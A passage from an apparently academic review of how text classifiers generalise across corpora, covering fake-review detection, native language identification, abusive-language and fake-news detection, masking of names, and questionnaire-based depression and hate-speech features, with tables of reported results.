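The highest accuracy on doctor reviews comes from a model that combines word meanings, sentence grammar and the emotions that a language model assigns to the whole review. *Cross-domain Fake Review Detection Based on Deep Learning* reports that it reached 83% on restaurants and 78.0% on doctors. The choice of trades suggests that these are the reviews Li and colleagues collected. If so, the doctor figure is 13 points above SAGE's. It is also above the 74.5% that a word-based classifier reached in 2014 when trained on doctor reviews, so some of the gain must come from a stronger model in general. The combined score doesn't isolate the contribution of the abstracted features.

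A detector from late 2026 did much worse when the subject changed more widely. Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista (2026), in *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection*, trained RoBERTa on the Chicago hotel corpus and Yelp restaurant reviews. When RoBERTa's confidence is low, their system retrieves similar labelled reviews and passes them to a language model, Llama 3.1, which classifies the review. On 3,000 reviews of other products, half of them fake, RoBERTa alone scored 57.9% and the full system 63.0%. After further training on 60% of those reviews, with their labels, they scored 83.0% and 84.3% on the rest. As with the five corpora of Panda and Levitan, most of the improvement came from labelled examples from the target domain.

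Older language models wrote the fake reviews in this test. The 83.0% may therefore measure how well RoBERTa learned to recognise machine-written text, which is a different skill from recognising a review by someone who never stayed at the hotel. The products, the site and the kind of author all changed at once, so the 57.9% can't be attributed to any one of them.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the full system, without further training, on a separate set of reviews, again of hotels. Only 10% of these were fake, a more realistic share. The system classified 76.6% of the reviews correctly, whereas calling every review genuine would have been right 90% of the time. About one in five of the reviews it flagged was fake.

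## Guessing a writer's native language: place names, essay topics and a case where words transfer

Studies of fake reviews have not found a cue that works for every kind of lie. There is more reason to expect reliable cues in native language identification (guessing a writer's first language from text in a second language), because a first language affects how people write in another. For example, Japanese has no articles, and Japanese learners of English write sentences like "This area is famous park". Teachers could use such a guess to tailor their feedback, and investigators could use it to narrow down who wrote an anonymous text.

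People from different countries also write about different things, which complicates guessing a writer's native language. *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019) lists the words most strongly associated with each native language in posts on Reddit, a discussion site. The list for Finnish includes "helsinki", "sauna" and "nokia", and the one for Polish includes "warsaw" and "tusk". These words suggest where a writer lives, but they don't show how Finnish or Polish affects their English.

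A neural classifier trained on posts from forums about Europe to choose among ten native languages was right 52.5% of the time on other posts from those forums and 25.7% of the time on posts from unrelated forums. Kumar and colleagues masked each language's 20 most telling words, mostly geographical ones, in the test posts, and in-domain accuracy fell to 32.8%. Part of that drop occurred because the classifier hadn't been trained on masked text, since retraining it on masked posts raised accuracy to 38.7%. Losing the words themselves still lowered accuracy by almost 14 points.

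Essay topics cause a similar problem. For years, most research used the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE), 6,085 essays by university students with 16 native languages. Teachers in each country chose their students' topics. In *Native Tongues, Lost and Found* (2012), Tetreault, Blanchard and colleagues counted the essays on topics that only one language group had written about. They found 542 among the 982 Chinese essays and 336 among the 366 Japanese ones, but only 2 among the 276 Russian ones. Only Chinese students wrote about the pros and cons of credit cards, so a dollar sign was enough to identify an essay as theirs.

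### Dropping the content words

The first response was to ignore content words. In 2005, Koppel and colleagues used function words, rare pairs of parts of speech, short sequences of letters, and spelling errors. They reached about 80% accuracy on five languages in ICLE. Many later studies did the same, assuming that such features carry no information about the topic.

*Native language detection with 'cheap' learner corpora* (Brooke and Hirst, 2013), first presented in 2011, tested that assumption. Brooke and Hirst divided 800 ICLE essays by speakers of four languages into two halves, one for training and one for testing. They first did this at random. In a second version, they kept all of a language group's essays on a given topic in the same half, so that the classifier was tested on new topics.

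| Features | Random split | Split by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Function words | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| Words and word pairs | 96.2% | 82.5% |

Character sequences lost the most, although they look the least like topic words. A classifier that counts pairs of letters will count more instances of "ko", "on" and "ng" than usual in an essay about Hong Kong, even though it has no entry for "Kong". Brooke and Hirst suspect that the words of the essay title raise the counts of their letter sequences in this way.

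The size of the effect depends on the set-up. In *Robust, lexicalized native language identification* (2012), Brooke and Hirst repeated the comparison with seven languages, and character sequences lost only 3.0 points. One likely reason is that Brooke and Hirst now recorded only whether a sequence occurred, not how often, and most common letter pairs occur somewhere in a 600-word essay whatever its topic.

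Scores for function words and part-of-speech sequences fell seven or eight points in the first experiment and about eleven in the second, so grammatical features are affected by topic too. Many of the French essays discussed literature, religion or politics, which call for formal prose, while many of the Japanese ones were about personal experiences such as travel. A classifier that uses only grammatical features can still separate the essays by this difference in style, which comes from the topics rather than the influence of French or Japanese.

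### Training on learners' journals

Brooke and Hirst concluded that researchers should train and test on separately collected texts. They gathered 154,702 journal entries from Lang-8, a website where learners write about whatever they like and native speakers correct their writing. In their first tests, they used 200 texts for each of seven languages. A classifier using words and word pairs was 91.8% accurate when trained and tested on ICLE, but only 44.6% accurate when trained on Lang-8 and tested on ICLE. When trained on ICLE and tested on Lang-8, it was 27.6% accurate, against 14% for guessing. It labelled most of the journal entries as Japanese, apparently because the Japanese essays in ICLE contained the most personal stories.

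More training data improved accuracy, most of all with words. On the simpler task of telling Japanese from Chinese writers, going from 200 to 1,000 training texts raised accuracy with part-of-speech sequences from 63.8% to 80.0%, but going to 5,000 added only three points. Accuracy with words rose from 69.8% to 83.5% and then to 90.0%. This makes sense because most words are rare, so a classifier needs many texts to learn which languages each one indicates.

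For the larger study in 2012, they trained on all the Lang-8 journals by speakers of the seven languages and tested on two corpora, ICLE and a set of exam scripts from the First Certificate in English (FCE). They also added a correction that they call bias adaptation. A linear classifier computes a score for each language, which includes a constant for that language, and picks the highest. Journals and essays differ in many ways unrelated to native language, so constants that suit journals may not suit essays.

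To adjust the constants, the researchers set aside 50 ICLE essays for each of the seven languages. If the classifier labels 120 of these 350 essays as Japanese when only 50 are, the procedure lowers the constant for Japanese and classifies the essays again. It repeats this until the count is about right, halving its steps whenever it overshoots. It adjusts all seven constants this way but doesn't change the feature weights, so the classifier can't learn ICLE's topics from the sample.

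With all features included, this step raised accuracy from 61.6% to 78.0% on ICLE and from 50.8% to 65.7% on the exam scripts. Classifiers trained on hotel reviews needed a similar step when they labelled nearly every doctor review fake. The procedure assumes that the user knows what share of the texts comes from each language, but an investigator with one anonymous letter would not have that information.

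The table compares kinds of feature within ICLE and across corpora. The three right-hand columns include bias adaptation, and guessing would give 14.3%.

| Features | ICLE, random split | ICLE, split by topic | Lang-8 to ICLE | Lang-8 to FCE | ICLE to FCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 58.0% | 46.7% | 35.6% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| Character sequences | 51.2% | 48.2% | 37.4% | 22.6% | 24.0% |
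| Part-of-speech sequences | 83.3% | 72.2% | 52.9% | 44.3% | 32.8% |
| Parts of speech mixed with function words | 87.6% | 79.2% | 67.4% | 59.4% | 33.4% |
| Words and word pairs | 94.3% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 68.3% | 35.7% |

Words score highest in every column, and they also transfer better than the abstracted features. After training on journals, a classifier using words scores 77.1% on ICLE, while one using part-of-speech sequences scores 52.9%. This contradicts any general claim that grammatical features transfer to a new corpus and words do not.

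### How far the counterexample holds

The words that transferred may have been names like "Japan" and "Moscow". Brooke and Hirst tested this by removing all proper nouns from their best combination of features, words plus the mixed grammatical sequences. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 76.5% on ICLE and from 70.0% to 65.7% on the exam scripts. The mixed sequences alone score 67.4% and 59.4%, so words other than proper nouns still add about nine points on ICLE and six on the exam scripts. Some of that gain may come from words like "Japanese", which software usually tags as an adjective, or from words for foods and customs, so these figures probably slightly overstate the contribution of words unrelated to the writer's country.

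Some of the most useful features were ordinary, correct English expressions, such as "decide to". French has a close equivalent, "décider de", but the nearest Chinese verb, "jueding", has nothing corresponding to "to" and tends to refer to major decisions. French speakers therefore have more reason to use the English phrase. A classifier that counts only parts of speech misses this evidence because it can't distinguish "decide to" from any other verb followed by "to".

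The reason Lang-8 worked so much better as a training corpus is less clear. Size doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers cut the Lang-8 data to equal numbers per language, leaving about as much text as in the ICLE training set, the classifier with all features still scored 59.1% on the exam scripts, compared with 39.1% after training on ICLE. They credit the absence of imposed topics. But Lang-8 users seem to be less proficient than the ICLE students, and their more frequent mistakes may make the influence of a first language easier to learn. Varied training texts are a promising remedy for topic bias, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

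Malmasi and Dras (2015), in *Large-scale Native Language Identification with Cross-Corpus Evaluation*, ran a larger test in both directions. One corpus was TOEFL11, a set of essays from an English exam. Tetreault and colleagues designed it to avoid ICLE's problem by spreading eight essay questions as evenly as possible over eleven native languages. The other corpus came from an online English school, whose students write emails, reviews, instructions and other texts. The two corpora share nine languages, so random guessing would be 11.1% accurate.

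| Features | School to TOEFL11 | TOEFL11 to school |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| Grammar rules from parsed sentences | 30.7% | 23.9% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 32.4% | 25.6% |
| All grammatical features combined | 33.5% | 28.4% |
| Single words | 41.8% | 42.5% |

Words again outperformed grammar, by eight to fourteen points, but that lead may come largely from names and cultural terms. These made up most of the words that best separated the languages, such as "Saudi" and "Mohammed" for Arabic, "Berlin" and "Hamburg" for German, and "Osaka" and "yen" for Japanese. Malmasi and Dras suggest excluding proper nouns but didn't report results without them. The school corpus also records nationality rather than native language, which makes place names even more useful.

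Some grammatical habits did carry over. In both corpora, Japanese learners tended to put subordinate clauses before the main clause, begin sentences with "Therefore" or "But", and leave out articles. The first habit fits Japanese, where subordinate clauses generally come first. These habits are good candidates for transferable cues, although a classifier using all the grammatical features identifies the right language only about a third of the time.

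Unlike "Chicago", the name of the city where the hotels stood, which can't help with hotels elsewhere, "Osaka" is a transferable cue if the test is accuracy in a new corpus. Japanese learners mention it in both exam essays and school exercises. It is still a poor cue for a linguist who wants to know how Japanese affects a person's English, and for an investigator, because a writer can easily lie about where they live. Adding more varied corpora won't remove the cue either, because people write about their own country almost everywhere. Variety weakens associations that differ between corpora, such as the one between Chinese and credit cards.

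Suppressing topics has had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to identify a writer's native language while making it hard for a second network to recover the topic from the first network's internal representation. This raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.4% on TOEFL essays answering a question absent from the training data, but lowered it from 25.7% to 22.9% on the unrelated Reddit forums. A classifier limited to function words, part-of-speech sequences and sentence length did worse on both, with 50.9% on the essays and 18.5% on Reddit. Without topic suppression, the network lost less than four points on the new essay question, as one would expect when every language group has answered the same questions.

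### Scientists write about different research

Learners make mistakes that published researchers mostly avoid. Stehwien and Padó, in *Native Language Identification Across Text Types* (2015), collected 54 computational linguistics papers for each of seven native languages, which they inferred from the country codes in the authors' email addresses. They removed titles, acknowledgements and bibliographies. Their classifiers used only words and word pairs.

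| Training texts | Tested on ICLE | Tested on Lang-8 | Tested on papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL11 only | 79.5% | 57.7% | 49.5% |
| Same corpus as the test | 96.1% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Both, simply pooled | 94.4% | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Both, with separate weights per corpus | 97.0% | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| Both, with learned combinations of words | 98.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% |

The first row supports Brooke and Hirst. A classifier trained on the words in exam essays identifies the right language for almost 80% of ICLE essays and half of the scientific papers, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Removing "Hong Kong" and the names of the countries and languages lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on the learner corpora and did not change it on the papers. However, city names and other cultural terms remained.

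The method with separate weights makes three copies of every word feature. One is active in all texts, one only in TOEFL11 and one only in ICLE. The classifier can then weight a habit that holds in both corpora through the shared copy, and a local peculiarity such as "Hong Kong" through the ICLE copy. The weights show that it learned French spellings such as "exemple" and the German habit of putting a comma before "that" from TOEFL11. From ICLE it learned "Hong Kong" and, for Turkish, a garbled code where an apostrophe should have been.

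The classifier mostly learned research interests from the papers. Turkish authors wrote about "suffixes" and "inflectional" forms, and Chinese authors about "translation". German authors' use of "allows us", from "erlaubt uns", was one clear trace of a first language. Stehwien and Padó conclude that training across text types can remove topic bias from learner corpora but not from scientific writing, where topics differ by country.

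The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Adding TOEFL11 reduced confusion between related languages in ICLE, such as French, Spanish and Italian, which suggests that the classifier had learned more about language. But the held-out essays also came from ICLE, so "Hong Kong" still helped the classifier answer correctly, and an accuracy of 98.9% can't show that the topic bias had gone. Testing on a third corpus would have been more informative.

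### Language models with the names removed

Large language models can attempt the task without training essays. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the TOEFL11 test essays and a list of the eleven languages. It identified 91.7% correctly, compared with 89.0% for the best earlier system, which had learned from labelled essays. A model used this way can't pick up the quirks of a training corpus for the task. It could still use a name such as Osaka as a clue that the writer's native language is Japanese, because the researchers left names in the essays.

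Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested whether such clues could mislead a model. They took essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and added either a signature with a name and address or a stereotypical remark, such as one about drinking espresso standing at the bar. They instructed the model to disregard names, addresses and cultural references. The table gives F-scores for Llama 3.3 70B; guessing would score about 25.

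| Essay | Original text | Names redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| With a misleading signature | 24.6 | 95.6 |
| With a misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 |

The instruction to disregard such clues evidently failed. Redaction solved the problem for signatures but not for stereotypes, which contain no names. Uluslu and colleagues infer that high benchmark scores come from superficial clues instead of linguistic analysis. Their own results suggest otherwise for names, because removing every name from the unmodified essays made almost no difference. The model's predictions follow names when they are present, but it can do well without them. The added remarks are also far more blatant than anything in a normal essay, so they show how badly a model can be misled, not what it usually relies on.

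In a stricter setup from the same study, the model listed errors of syntax, vocabulary and idiom in response to three separate prompts, and a final prompt had it identify the writer's native language from those lists. It scored 73.7 on unmodified essays and 73.1 on essays with a misleading stereotype. The stereotype therefore had much less effect than before, but the score on unmodified essays was about 23 points lower. Some of that drop may come from leaving out genuine linguistic evidence that isn't an error, such as a preference for "decide to".

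Cultural content could still explain the high scores on redacted essays. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*. They edited 450 learner essays from nine language groups to different degrees and masked names, nationalities and non-English words before asking GPT-4o to identify each writer's native language.

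| Version of the essay | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by people | 85.1% |
| Free correction by a language model | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 28.7% |

Correcting the spelling and grammar errors barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy, so the model wasn't relying mainly on them. Paraphrasing the essays lowered its accuracy a great deal, even though it kept most of the meaning. If GPT-4o had been guessing from the essays' topics, its accuracy should have largely survived the paraphrase. It seems instead to use phrasing, such as one Hindi speaker's repeated "As we know". The paraphrases may also have removed some cultural detail, though the researchers suspect that such detail helps explain why 46% of the Hindi speakers' essays remained recognisable.

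A different way of using a model did better on the same 450 essays, again with names masked. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence before each essay saying that a learner with a given first language wrote it. They then computed

score(language) = Σ log p(next token | that sentence and the essay so far)

where a token is a word or part of a word, and chose the language with the highest score. Llama 3.1 70B reached 92.0% on those essays, which come from a writing website, 96.0% on TOEFL essays and 84.1% on transcripts of speech. The website essays and the transcripts were not public when Llama came out, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. This is strong evidence that wording identifies native language across several kinds of text without place names, although the researchers didn't test the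 method against misleading stereotypes.

Native language is harder to identify in scientific writing. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained language models on abstracts from the research-paper site arXiv and tested them on abstracts in computational linguistics. The models sorted the abstracts into eight groups, including American and British English. The better model correctly classified 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025. Utami and Sasano attribute the decline mainly to translation and writing tools, but they did not remove topic information, so changes in what each country researches could also have contributed.

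They also had GPT-4o rewrite the older abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. The same classifier's F-score fell from 0.73 to 0.46, so wording matters here too, but 0.46 is still far above the 0.125 expected from guessing among eight groups. Some habits of phrasing probably survived the lighter edits, and the research topics, which rewriting doesn't change, may account for much of the remaining performance.

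## Abusive language, false news and depression: masking names and counting symptoms

A classifier that identifies a writer's native language can often rely on ordinary words in a new corpus. A detector of abusive language can too, but this depends heavily on how researchers collected its training posts. Abuse is rare, perhaps 0.1% to 3% of tweets, so a random sample contains few examples to learn from. Many researchers therefore collect posts by searching for words or topics that attract abuse.

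In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six corpora of online posts, treating every kind of abuse as a single class. They trained a fastText classifier on each corpus. FastText averages learned vectors for the words in a post and passes the average to a linear classifier.

The most widely used of the six corpora was collected through keyword searches on Twitter, and it contains many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in this corpus include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In another Twitter corpus, which is closer to a random sample, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse are all insults, slurs or swear words.

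Wiegand and colleagues tested the effect of the football words by running the classifier on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It labelled 70% of them abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the corpus lowered the in-domain F-score, averaged over the two classes, from 80.5 to 74.7. This drop understates the effect of topic words, because the researchers chose the 25 by hand from only the top 100. Other words may have revealed who wrote a tweet, since two accounts wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones.

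The F-scores below are for three of the six corpora.

| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia comments | Tested on near-random tweets | Tested on keyword-search tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Near-random tweets | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Keyword-search tweets | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Moving a classifier between Wikipedia and Twitter lowered its score by at most 3.5 points compared with training on the test corpus itself, while moving it between the two Twitter corpora lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Insults apparently mean much the same on both sites, so they are good transferable cues even though they are single words, like the shortcut feature "football".

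The football words explain only part of the gap. Only 44% of the abusive posts in the keyword corpus contain a word from a standard list of abusive words, compared with about 76% in the other two. A classifier that has learned to spot insults will miss many of the posts that don't contain one. The keyword corpus is also the smallest of the three.

More recent work suggests that changing the corpus can matter more than changing the language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual BERT on one English corpus and tested it on another with English, French and Arabic parts. They attributed the drop in performance on the English part to the change of corpus, and any further drop on French or Arabic to the change of language. The drop attributed to the corpus was much larger.

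Either of two differences between the corpora could lower a detector's accuracy even if it relied on no shortcut features. About a third of the training posts were offensive, compared with 88% of the English test posts. The corpora also used different labels, so the researchers counted every test post not labelled "normal" as offensive.

### Publishers and periods in false news

Checking news articles one by one is slow, so many corpora label each article true or false by its publisher's reputation. A classifier can then score well by recognising the publisher. *Capturing the Style of Fake News* reports that general-purpose text classifiers overfit to the sources in their training data.

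Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, tested whether measures of style avoid this. They trained on about 21,000 web pages labelled according to their publisher. Each test used 500 true and 500 false pages that had been shared on Facebook and that fact-checkers had judged individually. They kept all the text on each page, including menus, which probably made publishers easier to recognise.

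One set of style measures has 34 items, such as average word length, sentence length, the share of nouns and the use of each punctuation mark. Other sets add sentiment, readability or the LIWC categories. The table below gives accuracy on the Facebook pages. In-domain accuracy for the same features was 97% to 99% with words and 78% to 95% with style. Gradient boosting and random forests combine many decision trees, which classify a text through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features.

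| Features | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 66% | 68% | 63% | 61% |
| Words with TF-IDF weights | 68% | 70% | 64% | 64% |
| 34 style measures | 66% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| LIWC | 69% | 68% | 69% | 67% |
| 21 measures of style and sentiment | 59% | 60% | 61% | 64% |

The set of 34 measures beat words by at least nine points with decision trees, but had no advantage over TF-IDF with logistic regression or a neural network. As with the doctor reviews, whether abstraction helped depended on the classifier. The fairest comparison is probably between the best result for each kind of feature, 73% for style and 70% for words. Fine-tuned BERT reached 68%, and a fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters reached 71%. The Llama model is tiny by current standards, so its result is little evidence of what the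 best language models could do.

Hoy and Koulouri also counted advertisements, external links and links to Facebook and Twitter, on the theory that many false stories exist to earn money. Adding these counts raised the best accuracy to 75%, but they describe the web page rather than the writing. A reduced set of 33 features reached 76%. The researchers had chosen those features partly by how useful they were on the Facebook pages, so the extra point isn't a clean out-of-distribution result. Exclamation marks were the most important feature on both corpora, so they are a reasonable candidate for a transferable cue.

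Style can be a shortcut too. *SoK* (2023) examined a detector whose true training articles all came from Reuters. The researchers collected articles from Reuters and The New York Times and edited half of those from each source. The detector's accuracy was about 50% on both sets, no better than guessing, as would be expected if it had learned to recognize Reuters' house style rather than whether an article was true.

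Names cause a different problem, because their relation to the label can change with events. Suppose that 90% of the articles naming a certain politician are true in one year, and that a scandal then sets off so many rumours that only 40% are true the next. A classifier trained on the first year will still treat the name as a sign of truth, although it has become a weak sign of falsehood. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that, according to *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025), reduces the temporal bias that names introduce. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) hypothesises that reliance on particular events, such as a US presidential election, similarly hinders transfer to new subjects.

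### Replacing a name with its type

Delexicalisation, or masking, replaces a specific word with a label for its kind before training. "We loved Chicago" and "We loved Houston" both become "We loved CITY", so the classifier can no longer learn anything about either city in particular.

Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, tried several versions of this. In fact verification, a classifier receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The researchers had noticed that 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" in one corpus had the same label. One of their examples is a claim about an aircraft:

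| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Original | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service. |
| Names replaced by types | With ORGANIZATION, the MISC entered commercial service. |
| Types numbered | With ORGANIZATION-C1, the MISC-C1 entered commercial service. |
| Ordinary words replaced too | With ORGANIZATION-C1, the ARTIFACT-C1 MOTION-C1 commercial ACT-C1. |

A name-recognition program finds the names and assigns each a type, using MISC for any that fit no other category. Plain masking replaces each name with its type. The numbered version uses C1 to mark Singapore Airlines, the first organisation in the claim, and repeats the same tag wherever the airline appears in the evidence. A date that appears only in the evidence becomes DATE-E1. The broadest version also replaces ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with general categories, so "entered" becomes the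 category for motion.

Suntwal and colleagues trained a neural model on each version of two corpora. FEVER pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia, while the Fake News Challenge (FNC) corpus has much longer evidence.

| Version | FNC to FNC | FEVER to FEVER | FEVER to FNC | FNC to FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 69.0% | 83.4% | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| Names deleted | 66.5% | 75.3% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
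| Names replaced by types | 69.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Types numbered | 65.9% | 82.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary words replaced too | 45.5% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

Only replacing names with numbered types improved transfer in both directions, by about five points, and it lowered in-domain scores by one to three points. Replacing names with plain types did worse than leaving the text alone in both directions, which contradicts the researchers' claim that all their masking methods improved transfer. Replacing ordinary words as well as names gave the largest single gain, 10.6 points, but lowered the score on FNC itself by more than 23.

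The numbers probably helped because the task depends on whether the claim and the evidence concern the same things. Plain masking gives Singapore Airlines and a rival airline the same tag, so the classifier can't distinguish evidence about one from evidence about the other. The benefit of masking here therefore came from hiding the organisation's name while still showing whether the claim and the evidence mention the same organisation.

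Hotel reviews present a similar choice. If a program replaces every city name with CITY, a guest's comparison of a New York hotel with one in Chicago gets the same tag as a writer's mention of New York. A program that knew the hotel's address could use one tag for the hotel's own city and another for all other cities, which would be much closer to the feature "names the city where the hotel stands".

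Masking is most harmful when the answer depends on the specific name. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Munich is the capital of Germany" both become "CITY is the capital of COUNTRY", so without evidence a classifier can't distinguish the true claim from the false one. Numbering the tags doesn't always help. DATE-E1 and DATE-E2 mark different dates but not their order, so a classifier couldn't check a claim that the A380 flew before it entered commercial service.

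In one of the abuse detection corpora that Wiegand and colleagues studied, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts, so a classifier could easily learn to treat the word itself as abuse. Replacing the word with GROUP would weaken that link. But many definitions of hate speech cover religious groups and not, say, supporters of a football club, so using the same tag for both would discard a distinction the task needs.

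Masking also depends on the program that finds the names. In the aircraft example, it recognised "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the two mentions no longer matched. Language models now handle names better. *LiveFact* (2026) used one to replace the names in news items with other names, and a check found that 98.5% of the results were consistent and needed no correction. The purpose was to detect whether a model had already learned a benchmark's answers, not to test transfer. But swapping names, unlike replacing them with tags, leaves natural sentences for a classifier to train on.

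### Nine symptoms of depression

Style measures and name types come from general tools. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, instead based their features on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for depression. Its nine questions ask how often a person has had problems such as poor sleep, fatigue or little interest in doing things.

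The researchers wrote search patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and ran them over posts from 127 mental-health forums on Reddit and from a more general Reddit collection. They discarded matches that had a happy tone, were hypothetical or negated, or were about other people. They used the remaining posts, along with others that lacked the symptom, to train nine classifiers built on BERT, one per symptom.

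Each post by a user then gets nine symptom scores. A small neural network takes the scores for the user's first 400 posts, in order, and predicts whether the user is depressed. Nguyen and colleagues froze the symptom classifiers while training this network so that the classifier for poor sleep, for example, couldn't learn to detect something else.

They compared this with a model that had no questionnaire and passed BERT's full representation of each post to the final network. A third model added a tenth score, learned without constraint. The simplest method counted how many symptom patterns a user's posts matched.

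All three test corpora come from Reddit. In two of them, the depressed users are people who reported having been diagnosed. In the third, TRT, the depressed users come from a depression forum and the control users from AskReddit, a forum for general questions. The table averages results over three in-domain tests and six transfers between corpora. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed user scores higher than a randomly chosen control user, so 0.5 is chance.

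| Model | F-score, in-domain | F-score, other corpora | AUC, in-domain | AUC, other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no questionnaire | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Nine scores and a free tenth | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Counting pattern matches | 0.40 | 0.39 | – | – |

Using the questionnaire lowered the F-score by 14 points in-domain but raised it by seven or eight on other corpora. The symptom scores thus did better outright after the change of corpus, whereas the part-of-speech features in the deception studies lost less accuracy only because they started with less. Even counting patterns did slightly better than BERT on the other corpora.

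The model with the tenth score is the most informative comparison, because it differs from the symptom model by only one number per post. Adding that number restored all of the in-domain F-score that the symptom model had lost, but lowered AUC on other corpora from 0.83 to 0.78. Apparently one unconstrained feature was enough for the model to use corpus-specific cues again.

Most of the questionnaire's advantage comes from the models trained on TRT, where a classifier can score well by distinguishing members of a support forum from AskReddit users. Without those models, the average F-scores on other corpora are 0.46 with symptom scores and 0.44 with BERT. We would expect this pattern if abstraction helps by blocking shortcuts, since it could then help much only when the training corpus has strong ones.

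Part of the symptom scores' advantage also comes from where the models put the boundary between the classes. When trained on TRT and tested on eRisk, the smallest corpus, BERT and the symptom scores ranked users about equally well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85, but their F-scores were 0.15 and 0.41. A better threshold might have restored much of BERT's performance, though choosing one requires some information about the new corpus.

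The symptom classifiers were also trained on thousands of forum posts that weren't in the plain BERT model's training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of clinical knowledge. The study also didn't test the method outside Reddit.

### Ten questions about hate speech

Laws and platform rules define hate speech, which has no clinical questionnaire. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) turns such definitions into ten yes-or-no questions, including whether a text targets a protected group, whether it dehumanises that group, and whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it. A language model answers each question separately and is never asked whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree learns how to combine the ten answers into that verdict.

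They compared this checklist with ordinary fine-tuning of the same eight language models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives AUC averaged over the models, each trained on one corpus and tested on four others.

| Training corpus | In-domain, checklist | In-domain, fine-tuned | Other corpora, checklist | Other corpora, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
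| HateXplain | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning transferred better than the checklist for all eight models after training on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and broadest of the three datasets. The checklist transferred better for five models after training on HateXplain, and for three after training on Stormfront, which contains posts from a white supremacist forum.

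Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as consistently more robust. They base this mainly on relative AUC, which is the AUC on another corpus divided by the in-domain AUC. This measure favours models with a low in-domain score. The DeBERTa model trained on HateXplain had by far the highest relative AUC in the study, 194%. Its AUC on the other corpora averaged 0.29, much worse than guessing, but its in-domain AUC was even lower, at 0.15.

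The better argument for the checklist is that it can limit the damage from a poor training run. After fine-tuning on HateXplain, Mistral 24B had an AUC of 0.92 in-domain and 0.66 out of domain, while the checklist with the same model reached 0.90 out of domain. But the checklist needs a capable model to answer its questions. With Llama 1B, the smallest model, its AUC was only 0.57 after the same training.

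### Abstraction or a better training corpus

The figures below show how each kind of abstraction changed performance, in percentage points. The studies use different measures (accuracy, F-score or AUC), so the direction of a change is more comparable across studies than its size.

| Source of the features | Compared with | Change in-domain | Change on other corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 style measures, best classifiers | Words, best classifier | −6 to −10 | +3 |
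| Name types | Original text | −7 to 0 | −3 to −5 |
| Numbered name types | Original text | −1 to −3 | +5 |
| Clinical symptoms | BERT | −14 | +7 to +8 |
| Ten questions about hate speech | Fine-tuning | −6 to −14 | −4 to 0 |

Expert theory has an advantage over the other two sources because it gives a reason, independent of the corpus, to expect a relation to hold. Clinicians linked poor sleep and fatigue to depression before anyone collected these Reddit posts, so the association is likely to stay positive in other data. There is no equally good reason to expect false stories always to have more exclamation marks. However, the hate-speech results show that a model that learns from the right examples can still outperform a well-founded list of questions.

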